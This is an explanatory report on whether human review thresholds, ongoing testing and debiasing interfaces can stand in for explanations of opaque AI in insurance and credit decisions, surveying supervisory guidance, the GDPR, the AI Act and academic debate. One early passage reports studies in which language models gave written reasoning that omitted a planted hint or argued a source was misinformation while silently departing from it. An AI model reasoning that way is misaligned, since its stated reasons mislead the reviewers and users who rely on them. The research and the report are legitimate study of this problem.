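# Guardrails in place of AI explanations: human review thresholds, ongoing testing and interfaces that counter confirmation bias

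## What explanations are for, and the three safeguards proposed instead

Many organisations use AI systems whose individual outputs nobody can fully explain. A bank may know that its credit model predicts defaults well, yet have no one on staff who can explain a particular refusal. Some supervisors and researchers hold that three other safeguards can make up for the missing explanation: sending doubtful cases to a person, testing the system for as long as it is in use, and designing interfaces that make reviewers judge for themselves instead of simply confirming the system's output.

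KPMG (2026) describes an insurance fraud model that learns from past claims, each labelled fraudulent or not, and gives every new claim a probability of fraud. Claims above a chosen threshold go to specialists for investigation. Suppose an insurer runs such a model and has good evidence that its scores are accurate. A policyholder claims for water damage to a flat, the model returns a fraud probability of 91%, and the insurer stops the payment. The policyholder and the specialist assigned to the claim both ask why. The insurer's data scientists can show them the inputs and the code, but can't give them a reason that either could check.

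Insurers have a duty to handle claims in a "timely, fair and transparent manner", so the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) attaches particular weight to explaining claims decisions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) includes a sample reply telling a customer that the timing and nature of the incident matched patterns that call for extra checks. The sample assumes the insurer uses a decision tree, a model simple enough to read as a chain of if-then rules, but the insurer with the 91% score has no such chain.

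### Why an explanation can be wrong about the model

Explainability is the extent to which an organisation can give people an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand how a model works internally. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, but note that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two words the other way round. They also treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "to a certain extent".

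A decision tree is interpretable and therefore explainable. A deep neural network has thousands of parameters or far more, which interact in non-linear ways, and nobody can conclusively trace its output back to particular combinations of inputs. Engineers therefore use a second algorithm to explain the output. SHAP assigns each input feature a share of the prediction. LIME makes slight changes to the case, reruns the model and fits a simpler model to the results. A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output.

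All of these describe the model from outside it, and the description can be wrong. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from credit scoring. An explanation may cite stable employment when the model does not use employment. An approximate SHAP calculation, run twice with different random seeds, may return two different lists of important features. A lender may tell a rejected applicant that higher income, longer job tenure and a smaller loan would have secured approval, but withhold a second counterfactual, that a male applicant would have got the loan. This last explanation is true of the model but still misleads, because the lender chose it from among several true ones.

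Language models raise a further difficulty because they can write reasons for their own answers. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects what caused the output. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added a hint to a prompt, suggesting a particular answer. The answers shifted towards the hint, but the written reasoning didn't mention it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classifies the reasoning of three models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source document. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that its answer departed from the document. The most common pattern for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, at 65.1%, was to argue for treating the source as misinformation and then give an answer unfaithful to the source. Anyone who read that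 reasoning without the original instruction would see an argument that looked responsible and no sign that the model had switched tasks.

Experiments with hints can expose these gaps because the researchers planted the hint and know what the explanation should mention. A specialist reviewing a claims file can't check an explanation this way because they don't know what caused the AI's output.

### What people want an explanation for

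How much the missing reason matters depends on what someone wanted it for. Martens and colleagues list five purposes, two of which (improving the model, and learning about the business or the world over the long run) concern developers at least as much as anyone else. For the deploying organisation, meaning the body that uses the system in its own work whether or not it built it, and for the people its decisions affect, the list looks a little different:

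- Finding errors. If the specialist could see that the 91% rested on a mistyped date, the score would go in the bin.
- Detecting discrimination. A fraud model might lean on a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that complexity makes it likelier that such biases go unnoticed.
- Letting the affected person contest or change the outcome. Counterfactuals suit this purpose, because a borrower who learns that 15% less debt would have secured the mortgage knows what to do next. The policyholder with the wet flat needs something else, namely the content of the suspicion, in order to rebut it. IAIS accepts that insurers may have to withhold such detail in fraud cases, so even a fully explainable model would not always serve this purpose.
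- Assigning responsibility. If the insurer wrongly refuses the claim, the fault may lie with the developer, with the manager who chose the threshold or with the specialist who agreed with the score. Supervisors want explanations partly so that they can hold firms to account.
- Earning trust. Explanations can make staff and customers readier to accept a system. That is only a gain if the system deserves it, and Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can lead people to follow a flawed output.

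Not all of these purposes require explaining individual scores. An insurer can count errors, or compare how often the model wrongly flags customers from different groups, without knowing the reason for any single score. But error rates can't resolve the policyholder's complaint, because it is about one particular score.

### The three safeguards

"Guardrail" has a narrow and a broad meaning. Martens and colleagues use it for rules that programmers add around a model, alongside blacklists and whitelists, and many people know it as a filter on a chatbot. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body of psychologists, engineers and others who study how people work with technology, uses it for almost anything that protects people from a system. HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* contains eleven recommendations, which range from labels on AI output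 to legal liability for developers. Here, a guardrail means any safeguard around an AI system that limits harm without explaining the model. HFES would not exclude explanations. For safety-critical systems, it demands them along with displayed confidence and tests with real users, so it treats these measures as complementary. IAIS allows guardrails or human oversight to replace explanations when a system is too complex to explain, but experts disagree on whether oversight can do so, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* records.

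Human review of doubtful cases relies on a confidence score, the system's estimate of how likely an output is to be right. The organisation sets a review threshold, and outputs with lower confidence go to a person. In the arrangement KPMG describes, the threshold is instead a level of risk. A claim with a 91% fraud score is high-risk, and the model's confidence in the label "fraudulent" is also high. A claim with a 55% score is doubtful, so a confidence rule would send it to a person even if the insurer's risk rule let it through. The confidence rule works only if the system is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right. The system must also be able to detect unusual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, lists the belief that systems will hand over such cases as a flawed assumption. According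 to its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and even a system that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on.

Continuous testing checks whether the outputs are right, not how the model reached them. IAIS suggests, among other checks, tests on data with known outcomes that developers kept out of training, small changes to the inputs to see how much the output changes, and a growing collection of rare cases. It also recommends monitoring for drift, a change in data or conditions after launch that can make a system less accurate. For example, a wet winter that brings thousands of honest claims for burst pipes could make the fraud model less accurate. Reviewers need testing too. An insurer can track the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or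 change, but a low rate could mean either that the model is very good or that reviewers are rubber-stamping, approving outputs without examining them. A planted case, a test case with a known answer placed unannounced among the real ones, helps distinguish the two by measuring whether reviewers catch errors.

Changes to the reviewer's screen are meant to reduce overreliance, the acceptance of AI outputs that are wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, collects proposals from earlier research to show the system's answer after the other information, present arguments for an alternative, and display the uncertainty. Designers call a step cognitive forcing if it makes people think before they can accept an output. For example, the insurer might hide the 91% score until the specialist has read the file and entered an estimate. The aim is to make the specialist's judgement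 as independent of the system's as possible, without explaining the score.

### How a suggestion gets into the reviewer's judgement

That aim is hard to reach because of automation bias, a name writers often use for more than one problem. One form is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the specialist might refuse a claim because the system flagged it, despite finding a plumber's dated report of a burst pipe in the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a second form, familiar from aviation, in which people overlook a problem because the system failed to flag it. The specialist could miss a forged invoice this way if it had a low fraud score. Expertise offers little protection. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly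 when the suggestion was incorrect, whatever their level of experience.

Anchoring is subtler. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, defines it as giving disproportionate weight to the first piece of information received. For example, the specialist might have put the chance of fraud at 20% from the file alone. After seeing the system's 91% first, the same specialist might read the plumber's report, become sceptical of the system, and come down to 60%. That estimate disagrees with the system but is still 40 points above the specialist's independent view.

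Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a view already held or just suggested, affects what evidence people look for. The specialist pulls up the policyholder's earlier claims, notices that the policy is only four months old, and never rings the plumber. The resulting note is accurate but one-sided. *Stuck on Suggestions* distinguishes this selective processing of information from automation bias and anchoring, which it treats as undue reliance on the suggestion. An interface that hides the score until the specialist has written down an estimate removes the anchor, but a specialist can still form a hunch unaided and look only for evidence that supports it.

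According to HFES, people anchor on the AI's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which creates confirmation bias. HFES concludes that people do not reach their decisions independently of the AI, and that a flaw in the system can compound flaws in human judgement when the organisation using it hoped that one would cancel out the other. The HFES document is a policy statement, so its authority on this point rests on the research it cites. But if HFES is right, this undercuts the simplest argument for human review, which treats the reviewer as a separate check.

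The worry is older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed process plants and flight decks, where designers automated the routine work and left people to watch for faults. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log did not help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit may not apply to a claims specialist, who opens files all day instead of watching a dial. The problem with logs still applies, because a reviewer can tick a box to confirm having checked the score without taking it in.

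Bainbridge saw a worse irony in asking a person to monitor a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the person. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge argued, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. In present-day terms, this is a demand for interpretability, so human review may need what it is supposed to replace. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds the old warnings still relevant and adds new ones, including that AI's limitations are hidden from the people who work with it.

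A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can add more errors than they correct. *Human oversight of AI*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, imagines a DocBot that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while human doctors diagnose 80% correctly. Among 100 patients, DocBot would be wrong about 10. If each diagnosis is a plain yes or no and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, the doctor would be right about 8 of those 10 but wrong about 18 of the other 90. A doctor who overrode DocBot at every disagreement would therefore correct 8 errors and add 18. Having people review only low-confidence cases is meant to avoid this problem. If DocBot is right in only 60% of those cases and the doctor is still right in 80%, the review improves accuracy considerably. But the doctor may not reach 80%, since cases that are hard for the machine may be hard for people too.

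## What regulators and laws accept in place of an explanation

Financial supervisors have described in some detail when a firm may use a model it can't fully explain. Most of this guidance is advice or proposals, and it doesn't override the data protection and credit laws that entitle people to reasons. An insurer could therefore use a model exactly as its supervisor advises and still break the law.

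### Insurance supervisors let other measures compensate

The IAIS says supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where a system can materially affect consumers or the insurer's solvency, or where the law requires it. It makes an exception for highly complex systems, such as those that combine images, audio and text. If an insurer can't make such a system as explainable as it would otherwise want, it should consider guardrails or human oversight instead, and document them. If the risks are high, or the explanation tools have limitations of their own, the insurer could switch to a simpler model.

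According to a more general passage, some systems that process images, text or video are inherently hard to explain, but given their benefits, an insurer can compensate with measures such as human oversight or data management. Supervisors should then assess all the measures together.

Neither passage specifies how much oversight makes up for a given lack of explainability, or how many errors a reviewer must catch before the oversight counts. IAIS does ask that the people providing oversight be trained and independent of the team that developed the model. It also concedes that the opacity that makes insurers turn to human oversight weakens that oversight, because insurers buy many systems from vendors who give little access to the code or training data. To compensate, it proposes mechanical checks on inputs and outputs, backup systems, and kill switches that stop the system under conditions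 set in advance.

IAIS's *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper on the supervision* records opposing objections to the draft, along with IAIS's replies. The Institute of International Finance, a trade body for large financial firms, complained of vague quasi-obligations and singled out the phrases "meaningfully explain" and "sufficient levels of confidence". It also wanted the section to focus on transparency to regulators rather than to policyholders. ForHumanity, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI, argued that every AI decision should either go through human review at the insurer or be open to challenge by the customer, with a challenge leading to human review or a plain-language explanation. IAIS relied on its existing text for both points and rejected mandatory independent audits as disproportionate.

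The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, suggested that for generative AI an insurer could explain "how we set things up and where the data flows" instead of how the model works. IAIS answered that its guidance already allows for this. A policyholder given this explanation would learn how the insurer handles claims in general, but not why their own claim was denied.

Two of IAIS's edits weakened the safeguards themselves. In the draft, IAIS told insurers to ensure that AI systems operate only under the conditions they were designed for, and only with sufficient confidence. Japanese insurers and a global industry federation objected that nobody can rule out unexpected situations. In the final text, IAIS asks insurers to "work to improve the reliability" of their systems, and to make a system fail safely or pass the case to a person when it lacks confidence under new conditions.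 On testing, the Institute of International Finance had counted nine uses of "should" in two paragraphs, and IAIS replaced several with phrases such as "may wish to". After the consultation, IAIS also added the section that contains the general passage about compensation. The final paper therefore states the permission to substitute more broadly than the draft did, but its guidance on two of the substitutes is weaker.

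None of this binds an insurer directly. IAIS describes its application papers as advice and examples that add no requirements, and national supervisors decide what to do with them. The advice also gives the insurer whose model returned the 91% fraud score only limited leeway to go without an explanation, because IAIS counts claims decisions among those where explanation matters most.

### Explainability waivers

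Bank supervisors have regulated models for longer, under rules known as model risk management. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries and found that most never mention explainability by name but imply it throughout. Banks must document a model's theory and logic, and validators who had no part in building it must judge whether it is conceptually sound. Under some guidelines, the board should understand models well enough to challenge them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes furthest by treating a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. That standard is demanding, since half the firms that responded to a British survey cited in the paper reported only a partial understanding of the AI technologies they used.

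The rules also call for more frequent and more intensive checks on riskier models. A bank rates each model by how much depends on it, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs and assumptions are, and how it could affect customers. An opaque model in an important role will therefore probably get a high rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that, ironically, the rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

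They suggest two ways to relax this. The milder one, which they take from the European Banking Authority, is to make developers justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler challengers across a variety of scenarios. The bolder one is an explainability waiver, which would let a firm use a model that falls short of the explainability standard. They attach these conditions to it:

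- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional, simpler models.
- Its explainability gap is limited.
- The supervisor takes into account how risky the particular use is.
- The firm puts sufficient safeguards around the model.

Proposed safeguards include frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable and repeatable, including tests by third parties, and continuous monitoring of outputs under varying conditions. Supervisors may also require stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight to compensate for the missing explanation. Circuit breakers could halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly if a relevant flaw was found.

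This is the most developed proposal in the supervisory papers for using guardrails in place of explanations, but it is still only a proposal. The paper presents the views of its four authors, not those of the Bank for International Settlements, which published it.

The condition about a limited gap is the hardest to apply. A supervisor would need to measure how far a model falls short of the standard, but the same paper reports that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. Large language models would struggle to qualify on any measure because firms usually don't know how the underlying model was trained. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this may confine such models to low-risk activities. The waiver would therefore suit a moderately opaque credit model better than the systems whose opacity causes most of the worry.

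The performance condition can fail too. The paper acknowledges that Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute have said complex models don't always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. When they don't, the bank has no trade-off to make and should use the interpretable model.

The safeguards mostly protect against instability and sudden failure. A model that turns down the same honest claimant every time would pass a repeatability test, and it wouldn't trip a circuit breaker because nothing extreme has happened.

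Models that calculate a bank's own regulatory capital, the cushion it must hold against losses, get stricter treatment. Banning complex models here would remove an incentive to develop good ones, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a tighter output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own model can push its capital requirement below the result of the standard method. It is an unusually clear example of a guardrail because it caps the damage from a wrong model without anyone needing to know why the model is wrong. This works because the output is an amount of money, so the same kind of floor can't be applied to a yes-or-no decision about a claim.

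### Singapore, the EU and the United States since then

In November 2025, Singapore's financial supervisor proposed in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) that firms rate AI risk by impact, complexity and reliance. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities firms, replied that complexity is neither a reliable nor a future-proof measure, and that risk comes from how a firm uses AI, how far it relies on it and what the consequences could be. This is partly right, since a complex model that sorts internal mail can do little harm. But a rating that ignored complexity would leave out its effect on how easily people would notice that a harmful model had gone wrong.

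MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) lists the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy a firm gives the system among the factors for assessing risk, with stricter controls for uses such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), a firm that can't get enough assurance about a vendor's AI should put compensating controls in place, and should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service if the risk is still more than it can accept. Compensating for missing assurance from a vendor is narrower than compensating for a missing explanation to a customer. The guidelines still list explainability as a control, alongside human oversight and testing, and firms have until 7 October 2028 to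 meet those expectations in proportion to their risks.

The EU's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA (2025), published its final opinion on AI governance in August 2025, covering explainability, human oversight, data governance, fairness and record-keeping. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) interprets the opinion to mean that insurers should apply these principles together and in proportion to actual risk, an approach close to that of the IAIS. Another law firm, William Fry, notes that the opinion excludes systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, and that it adds no new requirements. The Act therefore applies to an insurer that prices health cover with AI, while the opinion applies to a fraud model for household claims.

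The United States moved the other way on 17 April 2026, when the banking agencies replaced their main model-risk guidance, which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the national bank supervisor's bulletin announcing the change, states that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it. The guidance still covers validation and monitoring, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-moving. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell cautions that those tools remain subject to the general risk-management expectations that apply to any bank.

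The same bulletin withdrew the 2021 examiners' handbook, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited as a model for deciding whether a system's explainability suits its use. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, so more guidance may follow. For now, the federal guidance contains no binding explainability standard that a bank would need a waiver from.

### Laws under which the reasons are still due

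Model-risk rules mainly protect the firm and the financial system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the guidelines they reviewed don't explicitly cover a firm's responsibility to the customers its models affect. Other laws do cover it, and under those laws the quality of a firm's safeguards matters little.

American credit law is the plainest case of a law that requires reasons whatever other safeguards are in place. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them, even if it tests its model every night and has a person confirm every refusal. The regulation expressly rules out saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes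 the rule, took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to state specific and accurate reasons. The Bureau added that lenders who rely on after-the-fact explanation methods must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular is only guidance, but the ban on citing a failed score as the reason is in the regulation itself.

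The reasons in a lender's letter have to be true of the decision, so the instability of SHAP becomes a legal problem. If repeated SHAP runs produce different lists of features, the lender has no good ground for choosing which list to put in the letter.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies beyond credit, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent or authorised by law. A firm that relies on consent or contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A federation of insurance intermediaries suggested to IAIS that a customer's second opinion could be a recalculation by an AI tool,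 but that would not meet Article 22's requirement for human intervention.

Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the person insufficiently creditworthy. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be acceptable to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

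That is a counterfactual explanation, which a firm can produce without understanding how the model works, so the court's endorsement makes the duty easier to meet for an opaque model. But a firm can disclose a harmless counterfactual and withhold a damaging one. The ruling partly addresses this by requiring a firm that pleads trade secrets to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and may see more than the customer does.

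The third law, the AI Act, lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right, in Article 86, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person made the final decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by adding a reviewer.

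Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, not of the model's internal workings. Suppose a bank officer refuses a loan after reading the file and can state the grounds, with the model's score as one consideration among several. The officer could probably explain the score's role satisfactorily without knowing what produced it. If the officer had simply followed the score, there would be no other elements to report, and the bank would have to explain the score or admit that it can't. Article 86 therefore rewards real human judgement in a way that American credit law doesn't.

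It doesn't help the policyholder with the water damage, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include fraud checks on household claims. The list covers credit scoring, with an exemption for fraud detection, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The policyholder has to rely on the GDPR instead, and their rights under it depend heavily on what the specialist did with the 91%.

### When human involvement counts

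Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply when a person is really involved in the decision. The claim under Article 15 to be told the logic behind the decision also becomes much weaker. In these cases, European law lets human review substitute for an explanation. This gives firms an incentive to add a reviewer in name only, which regulators and courts have tried to prevent.

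The EU's data protection authorities state in their joint guidelines that a firm can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, for example by having someone routinely apply the system's output without any influence on the result. The oversight must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

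The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in 2023 to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the fraud signals, but the court found that the company had not shown their role was much more than symbolic. A firm that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the reviewers had a real role in the decision, and an employee's name in the file won't be enough.

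A second ruling of the Court of Justice, from December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decisions because it only computed scores and the banks decided. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This applies even when a bank employee makes the final decision, if a low score leads to refusal in almost every case. The court didn't specify how strongly a bank must draw on the score for the ruling to apply.

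The UK put the test into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the British version of Article 22 with effect from February 2026. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Firms may now take solely automated decisions more freely if they don't involve sensitive categories of data, such as health, as long as they inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

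The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data, take account of additional factors and have the authority to go against the system. It says that automation bias can make a review meaningless, and so can a lack of interpretability, because a reviewer who can't make sense of an output may stop challenging it. This is a problem for using human review in place of an explanation. If a specialist can only accept or ignore an unexplained score of 91%, the regulator may conclude that the review wasn't meaningful, and the duties the insurer hoped to avoid would then apply. The specialist's best defence is independent evidence, such as the plumber's report, which can support a decision whether or not anyone can explain the score.

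### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and splits the work between two parties. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

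Article 14 of the EU AI Act names a cognitive bias, automation bias, which is unusual for a statute, but the duty is to enable overseers to be aware of it. An overseer can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

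Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Much of this overlaps with the safeguards that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attach to their waiver. However, the AI Act imposes these duties in addition to the right to an explanation in Article 86, and does not let deployers fulfil them instead of providing an explanation.

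Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026, postpones that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the amendments postpone, but it covers only systems that this chapter classes as high-risk. A borrower who was refused credit and invoked Article 86 in December 2026 would probably face the objection that no system yet has that status, and would do better to rely on the GDPR.

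## Arguments and opinions on whether safeguards can replace explanations

The law determines when an organisation has to give reasons for a decision. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether good safeguards ought to be enough. The people who think so seldom spell out every step, but their argument needs at least four premises:

1. An organisation may rely on a decision process that gets outcomes right, and treats groups fairly, often enough.
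2. Testing can show that a process does this, even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.
3. Where the model is weak, reviewers will catch enough of its errors.
4. The people affected are entitled to a good process, but not also to an account of how the model reached its output about them.

It follows that an organisation with good tests and good reviewers may use a model it can't explain. Hardly anyone rejects all four premises, and most critics concentrate on the last two.

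### Trusting what nobody can explain

The argument is easiest to make in medicine, where doctors have long prescribed effective treatments without knowing why they work. In *Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that if a hospital picks a less accurate model because its staff can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, rejects London's conclusion but compares his reasoning to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On that view, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

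People trust paracetamol even though researchers still don't fully know how it relieves pain. According to Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, people trust such drugs because of the clinical trials and the institutions behind them, and would stop trusting an approved drug if they thought the regulator didn't care about their safety. The comparison with AI is weak on this point because an AI system may be tested without a regulator's oversight, as when an insurer tests its own fraud model and reports the results to nobody.

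Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also recommend thorough validation, mainly because they think the available explanations are poor. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which region influenced the model, but not what about that region mattered. Doctors have to fill that gap themselves and tend to assume that the model picked up what they would have noticed, so the explanation itself contributes to confirmation bias.

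Reliability requires more than a good test result, though. Durán and Jongsma, as Buijsman reports their view, hold that an algorithm is reliable only if expert knowledge also supports the way people built and use it. A system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would fail this standard even if it did well on a test set, because experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality. The standard is easy to apply here because the only input is a face. A fraud model may have hundreds of inputs, so an insurer that wants to know whether the score rests on sound indicators needs an explanation of which ones drive it, at least in the model's general behaviour.

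Human experts are opaque too. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify data, yet it can still be rational to trust them. On this view, demanding a guarantee from AI that people can't give either is a double standard. Buijsman replies that people's imperfect accounts of their own decisions are still useful, because others can judge the stated reasons and disagree. For example, a claims manager can ask the specialist why a dated plumber's report didn't count, but can't get that explanation from a fraud score.

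### What statistics can and can't settle

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare explanation with two other ways of holding AI systems to account. One is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system behaves as it should. People trust encryption on this basis, and they can accept a lottery as fair without knowing why a particular number came up. But a proof requires stating the problem completely in formal terms, which nobody can do for judging whether an insurance claim is honest.

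The other alternative is statistical evidence of overall performance. If an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots, that is a good reason to use it, even if no one can explain a given landing. Statistics can also reveal some kinds of discrimination that explanations of single cases can't, because the pattern only shows up across many decisions. Krishnan (2020), whose work Buijsman discusses, argues that developers can even correct such bias without interpreting the model.

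Doshi-Velez and colleagues think statistical evidence works best where people can fully define the outcomes and can wait for some bad ones to happen and count them. It also suits strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for an injury from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design. An insurer could in principle compensate every honest policyholder it wrongly refused, without arguing about fault, but it would first have to identify them. In the insurer's records, an honest policyholder who gives up after a refusal may look like a fraudster who got caught, so the recorded error rate may be wrong.

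Even a correct error rate doesn't help the individual much. If the fraud model is perfectly calibrated, nine of every 100 policyholders with a score of 91% are honest, but the insurer can't tell from the calibration figures which nine. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, this kind of evidence can't be used to assign blame or innocence in a particular decision.

Apple's credit card business ran into this problem in 2019, when a woman complained that her credit limit was a twentieth of her husband's. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the company's representatives reportedly told her: "I don't know why, but I swear we're not discriminating." New York's financial regulator later examined the lending data and found no unlawful discrimination, so the representatives may well have been right about the algorithm. But their answer didn't explain why the customer's limit was so low.

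Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended requiring explanations from AI systems wherever the law would require them from a person. They also observed that people don't always demand reasons, because explaining takes effort. For instance, new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors don't. People expect reasons when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when they have grounds to suspect one. The policyholder with the flooded flat meets all these conditions, since the plumber's report gives grounds to suspect a mistake. Most of the insurer's other customers don't, and good statistics may be enough for them.

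The same paper gives an optimistic account of how to supply explanations. Engineers can treat the explanation tool as a separate system and test it by making small changes to a case and counting how often the explanation still predicts what the model does. A regulator could then require faithful explanations in a set share of cases, or only in some contexts. Under this approach, an organisation that wants to rely on explanations has to test them just as it tests the model.

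### Keeping records of the whole process

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that accountability should cover much more than the model. They take their approach from English administrative law, under which courts treat a public body's decision as a process that starts before the decision and extends to its effects. They call a process reviewable if the organisation keeps suitable records of its technical and human parts, so that others can examine both individual decisions and the whole process.

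They object to the focus on explaining models because problems often start elsewhere, such as in a system's purpose or its designers' assumptions. For example, if the insurer had labeled every abandoned claim as fraudulent in the training data, the fraud model would have learned to flag the kind of people who give up easily. A SHAP chart could correctly list the features behind the 91%, and the specialist reading it would still not know that the labels were wrong. A written record of how the insurer defined fraud would reveal the mistake.

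Cobbe and colleagues use the term unwitting opacity for cases where the people responsible for a system don't think to record what will matter later. An organisation can also obscure a problem by disclosing too much, whether on purpose or by accident, so recording everything isn't the solution. The right records depend on who will use them, because courts, auditors and professional colleagues need different information. Cobbe and colleagues also consider it unfair to expect the public to understand and evaluate models that they often have little choice about.

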